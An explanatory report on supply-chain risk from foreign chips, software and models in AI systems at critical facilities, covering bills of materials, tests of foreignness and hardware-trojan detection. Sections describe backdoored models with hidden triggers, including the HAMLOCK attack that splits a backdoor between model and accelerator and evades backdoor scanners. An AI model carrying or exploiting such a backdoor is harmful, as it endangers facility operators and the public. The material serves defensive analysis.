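# Foreign hardware and software as a security risk for AI systems in critical state facilities

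## What foreign dependence means for an AI system in a critical facility

A critical facility is a site or system, such as a power grid, military command centre or ministry, whose failure would seriously harm a state's security, economy or public safety. States now run artificial intelligence (AI) in many such facilities, but very few states could build that AI using only domestic parts. The chips usually come from abroad, as does much of the software and often the AI model itself. Some products also need a connection to a foreign company's servers to work. This dependence gives outsiders ways to disrupt the facility, read its data, or withhold spare parts and updates.

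States define their critical facilities differently, and Russia's definition is a convenient starting point because the statute lists the sectors. The Russian Federation's *О безопасности критической информационной инфраструктуры Российской Федерации* (2017), better known as Law 187-FZ, covers the information systems, networks and automated control systems that state bodies and Russian companies run in health care, science, transport, communications, energy, property registration, banking and finance, fuel, nuclear power, defence, space, mining, metals and chemicals. The owner ranks each system by the harm its failure could do to people and essential services, to Russia's political interests, to the economy, to the environment, and to defence and public order. Only systems that meet the criteria receive one of three categories of significance, so a power company's dispatch system can have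 a category while its payroll system has none.

That ranking does not depend on where the equipment comes from. Separate duties cover foreign origin, and according to B1's *Changes in the regulation of the security of critical information infrastructure (CII)* (2025), amendments effective from September 2025 and March 2026 tightened the law partly to strengthen technological independence.

Power grids mostly use AI in an advisory role. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid. A language-model tool from an outside vendor, OATI, checks requests to take power lines and plants out of service for maintenance. It flags anomalies and answers operators' questions with references to past requests and procedures, but the operators make the final decision. PJM,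 a grid operator in the eastern United States, uses a tool from a partnership with Google's Tapestry project to review applications from new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), sees possible uses for AI in outage planning, forecasting and checks on ageing transformers, but rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

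Military commands have put AI at the centre of their daily work. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), all US combatant commands use the Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and operational data. The American company Palantir developed and delivered NATO's own version, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, so for the alliance's European members it is a foreign product. This version can run models from France's Mistral and America's Meta. According to the Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the alliance has cleared it for its classified network.

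In an invented example, a regional grid control centre runs an AI tool that forecasts demand, sorts incoming alarms by urgency and suggests next steps to the operators. The server contains accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic, from a foreign designer. The language model is also foreign and is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines. The vendor maintains the tool over a remote link. The example is plausible, since *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a US national laboratory's alarm tool that runs an AI model on the premises.

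### The layers of an AI system

The lowest layer of an AI system consists of processors, accelerators, memory, and the circuit boards that connect them. American companies design most AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) points to the outsize importance of Taiwan's TSMC in chip manufacturing. Brackett adds that policymakers have largely overlooked less prominent parts such as field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. Defence systems, telecoms networks and some AI systems need these chips, which are made with older manufacturing processes in which China has built up large state-backed capacity.

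Firmware is low-level software that is stored on a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. Each device's maker normally supplies its firmware, so one server may contain firmware from several companies.

The operating system comes next, along with its drivers, the programs it uses to work with particular chips. Microsoft or a Linux distributor typically supplies the operating system. The chip's designer supplies the driver, so a buyer who chooses a foreign accelerator also gets foreign software.

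AI libraries are ready-made code for training and running models. Companies and volunteers in many countries write them and publish them for free. Brackett finds that nearly every AI system, including the leading commercial models, depends on such third-party code. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre), joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, gives an example of the risk. In 2024 someone compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed malware that mined cryptocurrency.

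The model turns inputs into outputs using parameters learned from training data. American and Chinese companies supply most of the widely used models. A buyer can pay for access to a closed model or download an open one. The sharing platform Hugging Face hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence think tank RUSI. Brackett reports that downloads of Chinese models there overtook downloads of American ones in 2025. The training data may come from the open web, from data vendors or from the facility itself. In the invented control centre, the foreign developer trained the model on general text, and the centre then trained it further on its own alarm records.

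The top layer consists of network and cloud services, including rented computing power, remote maintenance, and the servers that deliver updates. Large American companies dominate this layer. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure measures chip ownership, and not all of the capacity is for rent, but it suggests that a ministry without its own data centre will probably rent from a large American company.

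Beykou writes that an organisation that buys an AI-enabled product knows little or nothing about the training data, the model's parameters or the services that host and update it. Bills of materials, which list a product's parts, are meant to help. But even a full list does not settle which parts count as "foreign", since one company may design a chip in California and another may make it in Taiwan.

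### Three kinds of dependence, three harms

The layers reach the facility by different routes, and it helps to separate three kinds of dependence.

"Element base" is a common term in Russian policy for the chips and other electronic components in equipment. When these are imported, the owner depends on what the manufacturer put into them, because a circuit cannot be patched the way a programmer patches code. This dependence remains even if the system is air-gapped, meaning that it has no link to outside networks.

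Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software is sold ready-made to the general market. A facility that uses it did not commission it, has little say over its design, and relies on its maker for corrections. Open-source libraries and open-weight models raise much the same problem. Attackers can exploit this reliance through a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through a supplier, component or update that the target trusts. In the 2025 "Shai-Hulud" attack, for example, attackers took over a handful of popular packages in a public code registry, and routine updates spread the compromise. Beykou puts the number of affected projects at up to 25,000.

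Links to public networks create a continuous dependence. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the American and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, notes that some industrial devices now contain AI that may need the internet to function. (Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.) It also notes that a company in a foreign country is subject to that country's government and may have to follow directions that go against its customers' interests. A facility whose server has domestic chips and software is still exposed if the server sends every question to a model abroad.

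Any of these dependences can lead to sabotage, spying or supplier cut-off. In a supplier cut-off, a supplier or its government withholds deliveries, updates, licences or service.

| | Sabotage | Spying | Supplier cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported element base | A hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit, disables the server | A hidden component copies data and waits for a way to send it out | No replacement cards when the old ones fail |
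| COTS software | An update or a model contains a backdoor, a hidden way in that the owner does not know of | The program reports usage data to its maker | The licence lapses, or security patches stop |
| Links to public networks | An intruder enters through the maintenance link | Grid data pass through servers abroad | The provider closes the account |

The harms call for different remedies, and a measure that works against one may do nothing for another.

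Suppose a saboteur has altered the model in the invented control centre so that alarms from one substation drop to the bottom of the list whenever demand follows the pattern of a cold winter evening. An air gap would not block the trigger, which arrives with the centre's own readings. Tests might reveal the change if the testers happen to try that pattern. A more dependable safeguard is a separate alarm display that bypasses the AI, together with operators who still know how to use it.

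Suppose the same invented tool works flawlessly, but its maintenance link copies network diagrams and equipment lists to a server abroad. Testing the tool's answers would not reveal this, because every answer is correct. The centre can prevent the copying by blocking the link or allowing data to move through it in one direction only. CISA and the other agencies rank engineering records of this kind among the data most worth protecting, because they keep their value to an attacker for years. The agencies add that voltage or pressure readings normally lose that value quickly, but an AI model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer.

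A facility can lose access to a supplier's products without any malicious code being involved. In November 2025, carmakers ran into trouble when export controls hit Nexperia chips from China, after the Dutch government had moved to take control of the company's European facility. According to RUSI's commentary, the trouble came from a dispute between governments, and inspecting the chips would not have prevented it. Facilities can protect themselves with spare parts, a second supplier and a way to operate without the missing product. These defences can conflict with the defences against other harms. A control centre that refuses all outside connections for fear of spying also makes it harder to receive patches for known vulnerabilities.

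### What AI adds to the older problem

States worried about foreign chips and code long before they used AI in control rooms, and much of the problem has not changed. NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies hold that most of the risks to AI hardware mirror those of conventional systems. Gutwein (2026) argues in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* that AI stands out for its dependence on large-scale data, open-source software and foreign-made chips, though most ordinary servers also depend on the last two. The most important differences seem to be the model and the small number of companies that make accelerators.

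A reviewer can read a conventional program's source code line by line and check what each instruction is for. This isn't possible with an AI model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, often billions, none of which has a meaning on its own that a reviewer could check. The eight countries' agencies describe how an attacker can use this to embed a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves abnormally when the trigger appears and normally the rest of the time. Keeping the complete file on its own server, as the invented control centre does, lets an operator control who can switch the model off, but doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Researchers are developing methods to explain models' outputs, but CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners treat it as an open question whether those methods are good enough for industrial plants.

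AI accelerators have few suppliers, whereas an operator who distrusts one maker of relays or pumps can generally find another. Epoch AI estimates that chips from five companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Four of the five are American and one is Chinese, so almost every other state must in practice choose between foreign suppliers. Switching from Nvidia to AMD would still leave an operator reliant on TSMC, which makes both companies' leading chips. Beykou argues that the real issue is the lack of alternatives, not whether any one supplier deserves trust. That argument is persuasive for the risk of a supplier cut-off, but who the supplier is still matters a good deal for the risks of sabotage and spying.

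The third addition is that a sabotaged output can pass for an ordinary error. When a conventional control program opens a breaker that it should have left closed, engineers have a definite fault to investigate. AI models, however, routinely produce plausible falsehoods, and they lose accuracy as conditions move away from those in their training data. The agencies behind the guidance on operational technology advise against letting language models make safety decisions for this sort of reason, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose the invented tool sorts 1,000 alarms a month and misplaces 20 of them through honest error. A saboteur who makes it misplace one particular alarm on one particular evening raises the count to 21, a change too small to stand out in a monthly accuracy figure.

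Good records would at least let investigators review that evening, but many operators seem to lack them. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported that the state's regulators had warned a month earlier of new risks to critical infrastructure as utilities come to rely on AI. Without good records, a utility that finds a misplaced alarm may be unable to tell whether the model is poor or compromised.

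## Tracing the components and deciding which count as foreign

Before an assessor can work out how far a facility depends on other countries, they need a list of what the system contains. Few organisations seem to have one. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, a report by Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and the British innovation company Plexal, includes a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, 78 percent of whom said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The sample is small, but the respondents came from organisations such as Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems, which probably know their suppliers better than most utilities do.

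Official advice on building the list comes mainly from joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025). Seven foreign agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and NCSC-NZ, joined a revised edition in March 2026. The agencies advise each organisation to identify its suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors. They also advise it to require a software bill of materials (SBOM) and an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), and to keep a registry of the exact model versions it has tested and approved. The Oxford and Plexal report proposes a common vocabulary that sorts components into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, the "AI core" (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and user interfaces. It also calls for clearer rules on who is accountable for security at each layer.

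Neither document gives much guidance on country of origin. The agencies ask organisations to watch for data going abroad and to consider who owns a supplier, since ownership "may change over time". They leave each organisation to decide what counts as foreign.

### Building the inventory

A hardware bill of materials lists the physical parts of a product. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) provides a voluntary format. For a chip, the vendor fills in separate fields for the company that supplies it, the factory that makes the silicon, and the company and site that assemble and test it. For the finished product, one field gives the location of the brand's headquarters and another gives the factory, which may belong to a contract manufacturer in a different country. The buyer can then search by location. When China's zero-COVID policy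 closed businesses in Shenzhen, for instance, a buyer with these records could have found every product with a supplier there.

The list's level of detail depends on the vendor. A power supply may appear as a single line even though it contains dozens of components from companies the buyer has never heard of. CISA therefore recommends a separate, nested list of parts for each assembly. Even a vendor who follows this advice may not know about a sub-supplier that one of its suppliers failed to declare.

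The format has other gaps. It records the parts at the time of sale, so it goes out of date if the maker later switches to another chip. It names the provider of each component's firmware, but not where that provider got the code. The entries are also unverified declarations, so if a broker replaces the markings on a cheap chip with a better-known name, the false name goes into the list and looks like a true one. The format does have a field for date codes and lot numbers, which an inspector can check against the real manufacturer's records.

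An SBOM does the same job for software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with the NSA and agencies from 13 other countries, defines 17 fields, none of which is for a country. Nine fields describe the list itself, such as its author and date. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, relationship to other components, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, so a buyer can use it to check that two copies are identical.

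The previous edition, from 2021, called for only top-level dependencies, the packages that the developer chose directly. The new edition calls for every component, including the packages that those packages need. Suppose the vendor of the invented control centre's tool chose 35 packages, which brought in 356 more. A list of only the 35 could have met the 2021 standard.

The 2026 edition is also stricter about gaps. If nobody can tell who produced an open-source package, whoever compiles the list should mark its provenance as unknown. They should also state whether a missing entry is unknown to them or being withheld. An assessor will want to treat these cases differently, since they can ask a vendor for a name it is withholding.

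A digital signature shows that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it, but the list may already have been incomplete. Code that a developer copied by hand from another project is especially easy to leave out. CISA and its partners suggest binary analysis, which searches the finished program for components that the list omits. In the invented case, such a scan finds nine undeclared packages, bringing the total to 400.

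The components of cloud software are harder to list because its operator may change it many times a day. CISA and its partners acknowledge that issuing a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the operator and the recipients.

An AI-BOM adds the model and its data. The cyber agencies of the G7 countries have agreed on a voluntary list of what it should contain at minimum (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The list includes a hash of the model file, the origin of each dataset and how its creators collected and labelled it, the outside services the system exchanges data with, and a link to the hardware list. The field for the model's producer accepts several names, because one company may do the main training and another the fine-tuning. Another field records the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from.

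Lineage matters because a model's name may not show which earlier models it came from. A domestic company can download a Chinese model, train it further on local text, and sell it under a new name. The extra training changes the parameters, so the hash no longer matches the original's. The company could also use distillation, which trains a new model on the Chinese model's outputs and need not copy any of its parameters. In both cases the hashes will differ, so a buyer must rely on the developer's word or on tests of the model.

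Many developers provide very little of this information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected the records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran a tool that generates an AI-BOM from whatever the developer has published. The fields required by the file format were always complete, but those specific to AI, such as the model's limitations and a meaningful description of it, were often thin or missing. The tool may have missed some information that was there, but most of the gaps probably exist because developers did not write the information down.

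Some research systems produce better records. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, which logs the datasets and hashes during training and signs the result. Only the developer can use such a system, and only during training, so it cannot help an assessor with a model that already exists.

The last part of the inventory is a register of services and remote access. The G7 format covers outside services that exchange data with the system but has no dedicated entry for people who can log in to the system. An assessor can compile the register from contracts, firewall rules and account lists. For each connection, the register should list the company at the other end, the country where its staff work, what they can read or change, who at the facility approves a session, and what stops working if the connection closes.

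Contracts alone will not reveal every connection. The Oxford and Plexal report describes "grey zones" where responsibility is unclear. For example, build tools automatically fetch packages from public registries, and employees use outside AI services without telling the security team. Network logs are a better way to find these connections.

### The invented control centre's inventory

If the invented control centre is outside the United States, China and Taiwan, and a domestic company sold it the AI tool and maintains the tool, the inventory might look like this.

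| Item | Origin | Where the assessor finds it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight accelerator cards | Designed in the US, with chips made in Taiwan | Hardware list | Where the chips were assembled and tested |
| Server board | Assembled in China | Hardware list | Who made many of the smaller chips |
| Firmware on the board and cards | Several foreign companies | Hardware list, which gives only the provider | Who wrote the code |
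| 400 software packages | Companies and volunteers in many countries | SBOM and binary scan | The producers of 12 packages |
| Open-weight language model | Chinese developer | AI-BOM | Most of the training data |
| Alarm records for further training | The centre itself | AI-BOM | Whether the vendor kept a copy |
| Remote maintenance link | Domestic vendor, with a subcontractor abroad at night | Service register | Who else the subcontractor works for |

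The assessor discovered the subcontractor, which is not named in the contract, because the maintenance sessions after 10 p.m. came from foreign network addresses. On paper, this link was the most domestic part of the system apart from the centre's own data.

### Five tests of foreignness

Several rows of this table list more than one country. CISA faced this problem when it compared its hardware format with others, some of which have a single "Country of Origin" field. It concluded that nobody can automatically match that field to the location fields in CISA's format, and that whoever converts the data must decide case by case. Laws have their own definitions, such as those in US Executive Order 14420, and a facility has to follow the ones that bind it. To assess risk, however, it is more useful to ask five separate questions.

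The place of manufacture is where the product was made or assembled. People at the factory can alter it, and a war, an earthquake or an export ban there can stop deliveries. This test works well for hardware but rather badly for software, which may have authors on several continents.

Ownership means control of the supplier, up to the ultimate parent company. An owner can replace the managers, move production or end a product line. A company can change owners after the facility buys its product, so an ownership entry needs a date and a periodic check.

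Legal jurisdiction determines which governments can give binding orders to the supplier or its staff. There may be several, and they may disagree, as in the Nexperia dispute. A foreign-owned company with a local office must obey local law, but its parent is still bound by the law of its home country.

The party that controls a design decides what the circuit or code does and holds the files needed to check or change it. A factory that builds from someone else's drawings may not know what much of the circuit is for.

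Signed updates, licence checks and remote sessions can all give someone the power to change or disable a product after installation. A facility can't change where a product was made, but it can often limit this power, for instance by refusing automatic updates.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the tests from the point of view of the invented control centre.

| | Manufacture | Ownership | Jurisdiction | Design | Update or disable |
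|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerator made in Taiwan | Taiwan | US | US and Taiwan | US | US designer, through drivers and firmware |
| Chinese model run offline | China | China | China | China | The centre |
| Open-source package with maintainers in a rival state | No single place | Often unclear | The maintainers' state and the host's | The maintainers | Maintainers publish, the centre installs |
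| "Domestic" board built to a foreign design | Home | Home | Home | Abroad | Whoever signs the firmware |

The accelerator's country of manufacture, Taiwan, is a poor guide to who has power over it. The American designer decides what the chip does and supplies the software that runs it, and the US government already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Taiwan matters mainly for supply, because replacement cards depend on its factories, and to a lesser extent because the hardware could be tampered with during production. For a facility in the United States, the same card would be foreign mainly in its place of manufacture. Assessors in different countries can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about identical hardware.

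The Chinese model is foreign on four tests, but running it offline changes the result of the fifth. Its developer cannot withdraw the copy on the centre's server or read operators' questions. If the centre used the same model through the developer's cloud service, the developer could do both. Running the model offline therefore sharply reduces the risks of spying and supplier cut-off, but the risk of sabotage remains because a hidden trigger would still work.

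The model in the invented centre runs locally and normally works offline, but its server has a maintenance link through which anyone with sufficient rights could replace the model file. The assessor should therefore check what the vendor and its subcontractor can do before recording that the centre controls updates.

Open-source code is the hardest to classify. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an opinion article on defence software, describes how easyjson, a widely used library for the Go programming language, drew scrutiny in 2025 because of its links to engineers at the Russian company VK. The library is hosted on GitHub, an American platform, but the account belongs to a VK subsidiary, and the US Treasury had sanctioned VK's chief executive in 2022. Nobody identified any malicious code. Anyone can copy and inspect the library for free, but the people who approve changes to it may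 live under a government that could put pressure on them.

For such a package, the answer depends on how the facility uses it. A centre keeps much of the control over updates if it stays on one fixed version, checks its hash and reviews each new release before installing it, but the maintainers have that control if the centre's build tools automatically fetch the latest version. An SBOM would show the same package name in both cases.

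The SBOM would not show who the maintainers are, either. Just Security recommends that reviewers of the most critical systems combine the SBOM with code repository and build records, then check the contributors against sanctions lists and company registries. This is sensible for a few important packages but would be a lot of work for all 400. A contributor who wants to hide an affiliation can also use a false name.

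The last case is a board that the centre might buy to replace the Chinese one. A local company makes it in a local factory, but to a design licensed from abroad. The board counts as domestic under the tests of manufacture, ownership and jurisdiction. However, the factory will reproduce any flaw or hidden function in the design, and the foreign licensor may be the only company that can sign new firmware.

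Local production still has some value because the factory can keep making boards during a dispute, as long as it has chips and the right to use the design, and because local staff control the production line. The centre gains more if it worries mainly about tampering in the factory than if it worries mainly about what the designer has put in the drawings.

### From foreign to riskier

The tests so far show only who has what kind of power over a component. Showing that foreign power over a component makes it more dangerous requires a further argument, which for sabotage and spying needs four premises.

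First, someone a foreign state can influence must have access to the component, either before delivery or afterwards through updates and maintenance. This premise is usually the easiest to establish, and the five tests mainly serve that purpose. It holds for both the server board and the night-time maintenance sessions.

Second, the foreign government must be able to compel or persuade that person to act. Many governments have legal powers over companies on their territory and can also use informal pressure. This assumption is less likely to hold for an open-source project whose maintainers live in several countries, since any one of them might notice a suspicious change and object to it.

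Third, the government needs a motive to harm or spy on this particular facility, and the benefit has to outweigh the risks. Discovery could ruin an exporter's reputation and close foreign markets to it. A state might accept that risk in a war but not in peacetime, which is a reason to worry about functions that stay dormant for years. This premise distinguishes rivals from allies more than the others do, although allies also spy on each other.

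Fourth, the facility must be unlikely to detect the interference in time. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux distributions, is good evidence of this. According to Just Security, a contributor spent three years earning a maintainer's rights before inserting it. Automated security tools missed it, and it was discovered in 2024 only because someone investigated unusually high processor use. A hidden trigger in an AI model could be even harder to find.

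If any premise fails, so does the argument, and this can be made explicit by multiplying probabilities:

P(undetected attack) = P(access) × P(compulsion) × P(decision to attack) × P(no detection)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented figures for a supplier in a rival state of 0.9 for access, 0.8 for compulsion, 0.02 for a decision to attack and 0.7 for no detection, the combined probability is about 1 percent. For a supplier in an allied state with the same access and legal powers, the probability of a decision to attack might be 0.001, which lowers the result to about 0.05 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the calculation shows that "foreign" is too broad a category, because nearly all of the difference comes from which foreign state the supplier is in.

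A 1 percent risk from a foreign component is a reason to prefer a domestic one only if the domestic one is safer overall. A small local supplier with few security staff may be easier for the same rival to infiltrate.

Supplier cut-off requires less. The government still needs power over the supplier and a reason to use it, but no one has to tamper with the product, and secrecy is unnecessary because an export ban works in public.

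Critics object that origin is a poor proxy for security. SolarWinds was an American company, yet its software updates gave Russian intelligence access to US government networks in 2020. Easyjson did have a Russian link, but no malicious code turned up in it. Origin labels are also unreliable, as the licensed board and the renamed Chinese model show. A rule against foreign products can push a facility towards a less widely tested domestic one.

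These are strong points against substituting origin for inspection, but origin still matters. In the SolarWinds case, a foreign state attacked through a domestic supplier, but it first had to break into that supplier. A state that can give orders to its own supplier may be able to skip that step. Origin also bears on who will control future versions of a component. Reviewing today's version of a library and finding nothing wrong reveals little about that, which is the main reason Just Security gives for examining maintainers as well as code.

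The evidence on either side consists of a few well-known incidents, which show that both kinds of attack are possible but not how often foreign or domestic components are compromised. The objection seems right about ordinary software flaws, since a component's nationality reveals very little about them. For deliberate sabotage or spying by a hostile state, origin is moderately useful, mostly for deciding which components deserve expensive tests. The objection largely fails for supplier cut-off, because that risk comes from a government's legal power over the supplier.

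## Checking chips, boards and other hardware

Hardware is probably the hardest part of an AI system to check. An attacker might need to change fewer than a hundred of the tens of billions of transistors in an accelerator, and the most thorough way to inspect a chip destroys it.

### Where an attacker can alter hardware

Most companies that design chips do not own a factory. They send a layout file, which specifies the shape of every transistor and wire, to a foundry that makes the chips (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026). Other companies then put the silicon into its protective case, solder it to a board and ship it. An attacker could tamper with the hardware at any of these stages, but each makes different demands on the attacker.

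| Stage | What the attacker needs | What the attack reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An insider at the design company, or control of its design software | Every chip of that model |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Influence over a company that sells ready-made blocks to designers | Every chip that contains the block |
| Fabrication | Access to the layout file or the foundry's masks, and the skill to change a finished layout | Every chip made from that file |
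| Packaging | A substitute chip that fits the case and behaves like the original | Batches that pass through one plant |
| Board assembly | Control of an assembly line, plus an extra part or altered firmware | One production run |
| Transit and repair | A few hours alone with the equipment | A few machines, perhaps for one chosen customer |

An attack on the hardware's design reaches the most machines but gives the attacker little control over where they end up. A designer who hides a function in a mass-market accelerator needs a trigger that occurs in the target facility and almost nowhere else. Intercepting hardware in transit avoids this problem because the attacker can tamper only with shipments to chosen targets. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe US National Security Agency staff opening shipments of network equipment bound for selected customers, installing implants and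 sending the equipment on.

Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single foundry employee with access to the layout files could swap one circuit element for another, and the foundry would then produce the altered chips by its normal process. A hacker who broke into the portal where designers submit their files could do the same.

Firmware is easiest to alter during programming, repair and refurbishment, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026). Staff reprogram devices at those stages anyway, so an unauthorised change attracts little attention. If the invented control centre buys a refurbished accelerator card as a spare, the card's firmware is a greater concern than its circuits.

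### How a hardware trojan works

A typical hardware trojan has two parts. The trigger is a small circuit that detects a condition, such as a certain number on a data line or a certain sequence of events. The payload is the circuit that then does the harm, for instance by corrupting a result, copying a secret key or shutting down the chip.

Attackers choose rare triggers so that ordinary tests will not set them off. If the trigger is one specific 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers per second could need up to 585 years to reach it. But a rare trigger is also harder for the attacker to use, because someone has to get that number through all the software running on the chip and into the right part of it. Spying on an air-gapped system is harder still, because the payload also needs a way to send the data out.

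### Splitting an attack between the model and the chip

An attacker can also put half of the attack in the AI model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with image classifiers, using a small square pattern in the picture as the trigger.

In an ordinary model backdoor, the model contains the whole attack and gives the wrong answer whenever the pattern appears in its input. HAMLOCK split the attack between the model and the accelerator. It altered only one to three of the model's artificial neurons so that they produced an unusually large number when the pattern was present, while the rest of the model still gave the right answer. In the accelerator, one small circuit compared those neurons' outputs with a threshold. If they exceeded it, a second circuit raised the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others.

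The altered models gave the attacker's answer for 93 to 100 percent of the pictures with the pattern when they ran on the altered hardware, but for at most 0.6 percent on normal hardware. Two programs that scan models for backdoors found none in the altered models. One of these programs searches for a pattern that makes the model err, and no such pattern existed until the model ran on the altered chip.

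The result is less alarming for a typical AI server because Amgain and colleagues studied custom accelerators for small devices and excluded GPUs, the general-purpose accelerators that most AI servers use. They also generated the circuits with chip-design software but did not build them. They argue that power measurements and functional tests would miss the trojan, but they did not try either. The extra circuits took up at most 0.1 percent of the chip's area, which supports their argument, but in one design the circuits raised power consumption by 3.4 percent, which a careful tester might notice.

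The attacker must also control both the model and the hardware. In the invented control centre, the model comes from a Chinese developer and the accelerators come from an American designer and a Taiwanese foundry. An attacker would have to influence both supply chains, or alter the model later through the maintenance link. A vendor that sells its own model on its own accelerator already controls both. For such a bundle, scanning the model file on another computer proves little. Running the model on two makers' hardware and comparing the answers would be more useful, although the comparison reveals something only when the trigger appears.

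### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to look for a trojan is to photograph the circuit. A laboratory grinds and etches away the back of the chip and photographs the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compares the images with the layout file, cell by cell. A cell is a small standard circuit that performs one operation, such as reversing a signal, and a chip contains millions of them.

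*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of this method. A "red team" created 40 differences between four chips and their layout files, at random positions among 3.4 million cells. In 16 places the chip had an extra cell, and in the other 24 it had a different cell from the one in the file. A "blue team" then had to find the differences.

The blue team found 37 of the 40. Puschner and colleagues report that all three misses were replaced cells in the most advanced chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. (The number names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.) The software also raised 517 false alarms, many caused by dust or debris, but that is few enough for people to check by eye. The microscope took 23 to 53 hours per chip.

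These chips were tiny compared with AI chips. Photographing the examined area of the 28-nanometre chip, just under one square millimetre, took about 36 hours. Nvidia's H100 accelerator measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same rate would need about three and a half years to photograph it. A laboratory could use several microscopes or faster ones, but the H100's circuits are much finer and would need sharper images.

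Sharper images may not be enough to tell all cells apart. The 2023 study left it unclear whether the blue team missed the three cells because the images were noisy or because the cells looked alike. Dorschel and colleagues removed the noise from the same images by averaging up to 50 examples of each type of cell. Most types were then easy to tell apart, but the 28-nanometre set contained five pairs of cells that do different things and look identical in this kind of image. The older sets contained one such pair or none. In most of the look-alike pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other.

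To show why this matters, the researchers changed the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected memory. A 65-nanometre version needed three swaps. The researchers never manufactured either version. They also knew which cells to change because they had generated the layouts themselves. An intruder at a foundry would first have to work that out. Because this trojan is always active, a program that tries to read protected memory would expose it.

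Only the chip's designer can apply the remedy, which is to bar look-alike cell types from the design. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine look-alike types from the 28-nanometre design, its area, delay and power consumption each rose by less than 0.05 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The researchers' comparison method also found all of the red team's original changes, including the three that the blue team had missed.

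Imaging can only show whether a chip matches its layout file. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is clean, but if an insider put the trojan into the design, the chip and the file will match. Buyers of COTS chips can rarely make the comparison at all, because designers guard their layout files as trade secrets. A large government customer might negotiate access, but a control centre that buys eight cards could not.

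### Testing a chip without its design

A buyer without the layout file can still run functional tests, which feed the chip inputs and compare its outputs with those in the documentation. These tests are fast and catch defective chips and crude fakes, but they normally miss a trojan with a rare trigger.

Testers are more likely to find tampering if they deliberately produce rare events inside the chip, because an attacker is likely to use one as a hidden trigger. Identifying these events normally requires the chip's design. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by studying a different processor whose design is public. They ran ordinary programs on a simulation of it and noted which internal signals seldom changed. A language model then wrote test programs to activate those signals, and tried again with feedback when a program failed. Finally, the researchers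 ran the programs on two other processors, whose designs they treated as secret.

On the first processor, which shares the public one's instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out), the programs activated 253 of the 304 rarest events. The share ranged from 79 to 100 percent across parts of the processor. On the second, which has a similar instruction set, they activated 86 of 101. Triggers that require several events in sequence were harder to activate. In the part of the first processor where the programs did worst, they activated only about 60 percent of these triggers.

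These figures measure how many possible triggers the programs activated, not how many trojans they caught. A tester must still notice the payload, which is easy if it crashes the chip but hard if it quietly weakens an encryption key. Hasan and colleagues also tested only simulations of small open-source processors. Their approach needs a public design that resembles the suspect chip, and the owner of an Nvidia accelerator would struggle to find one.

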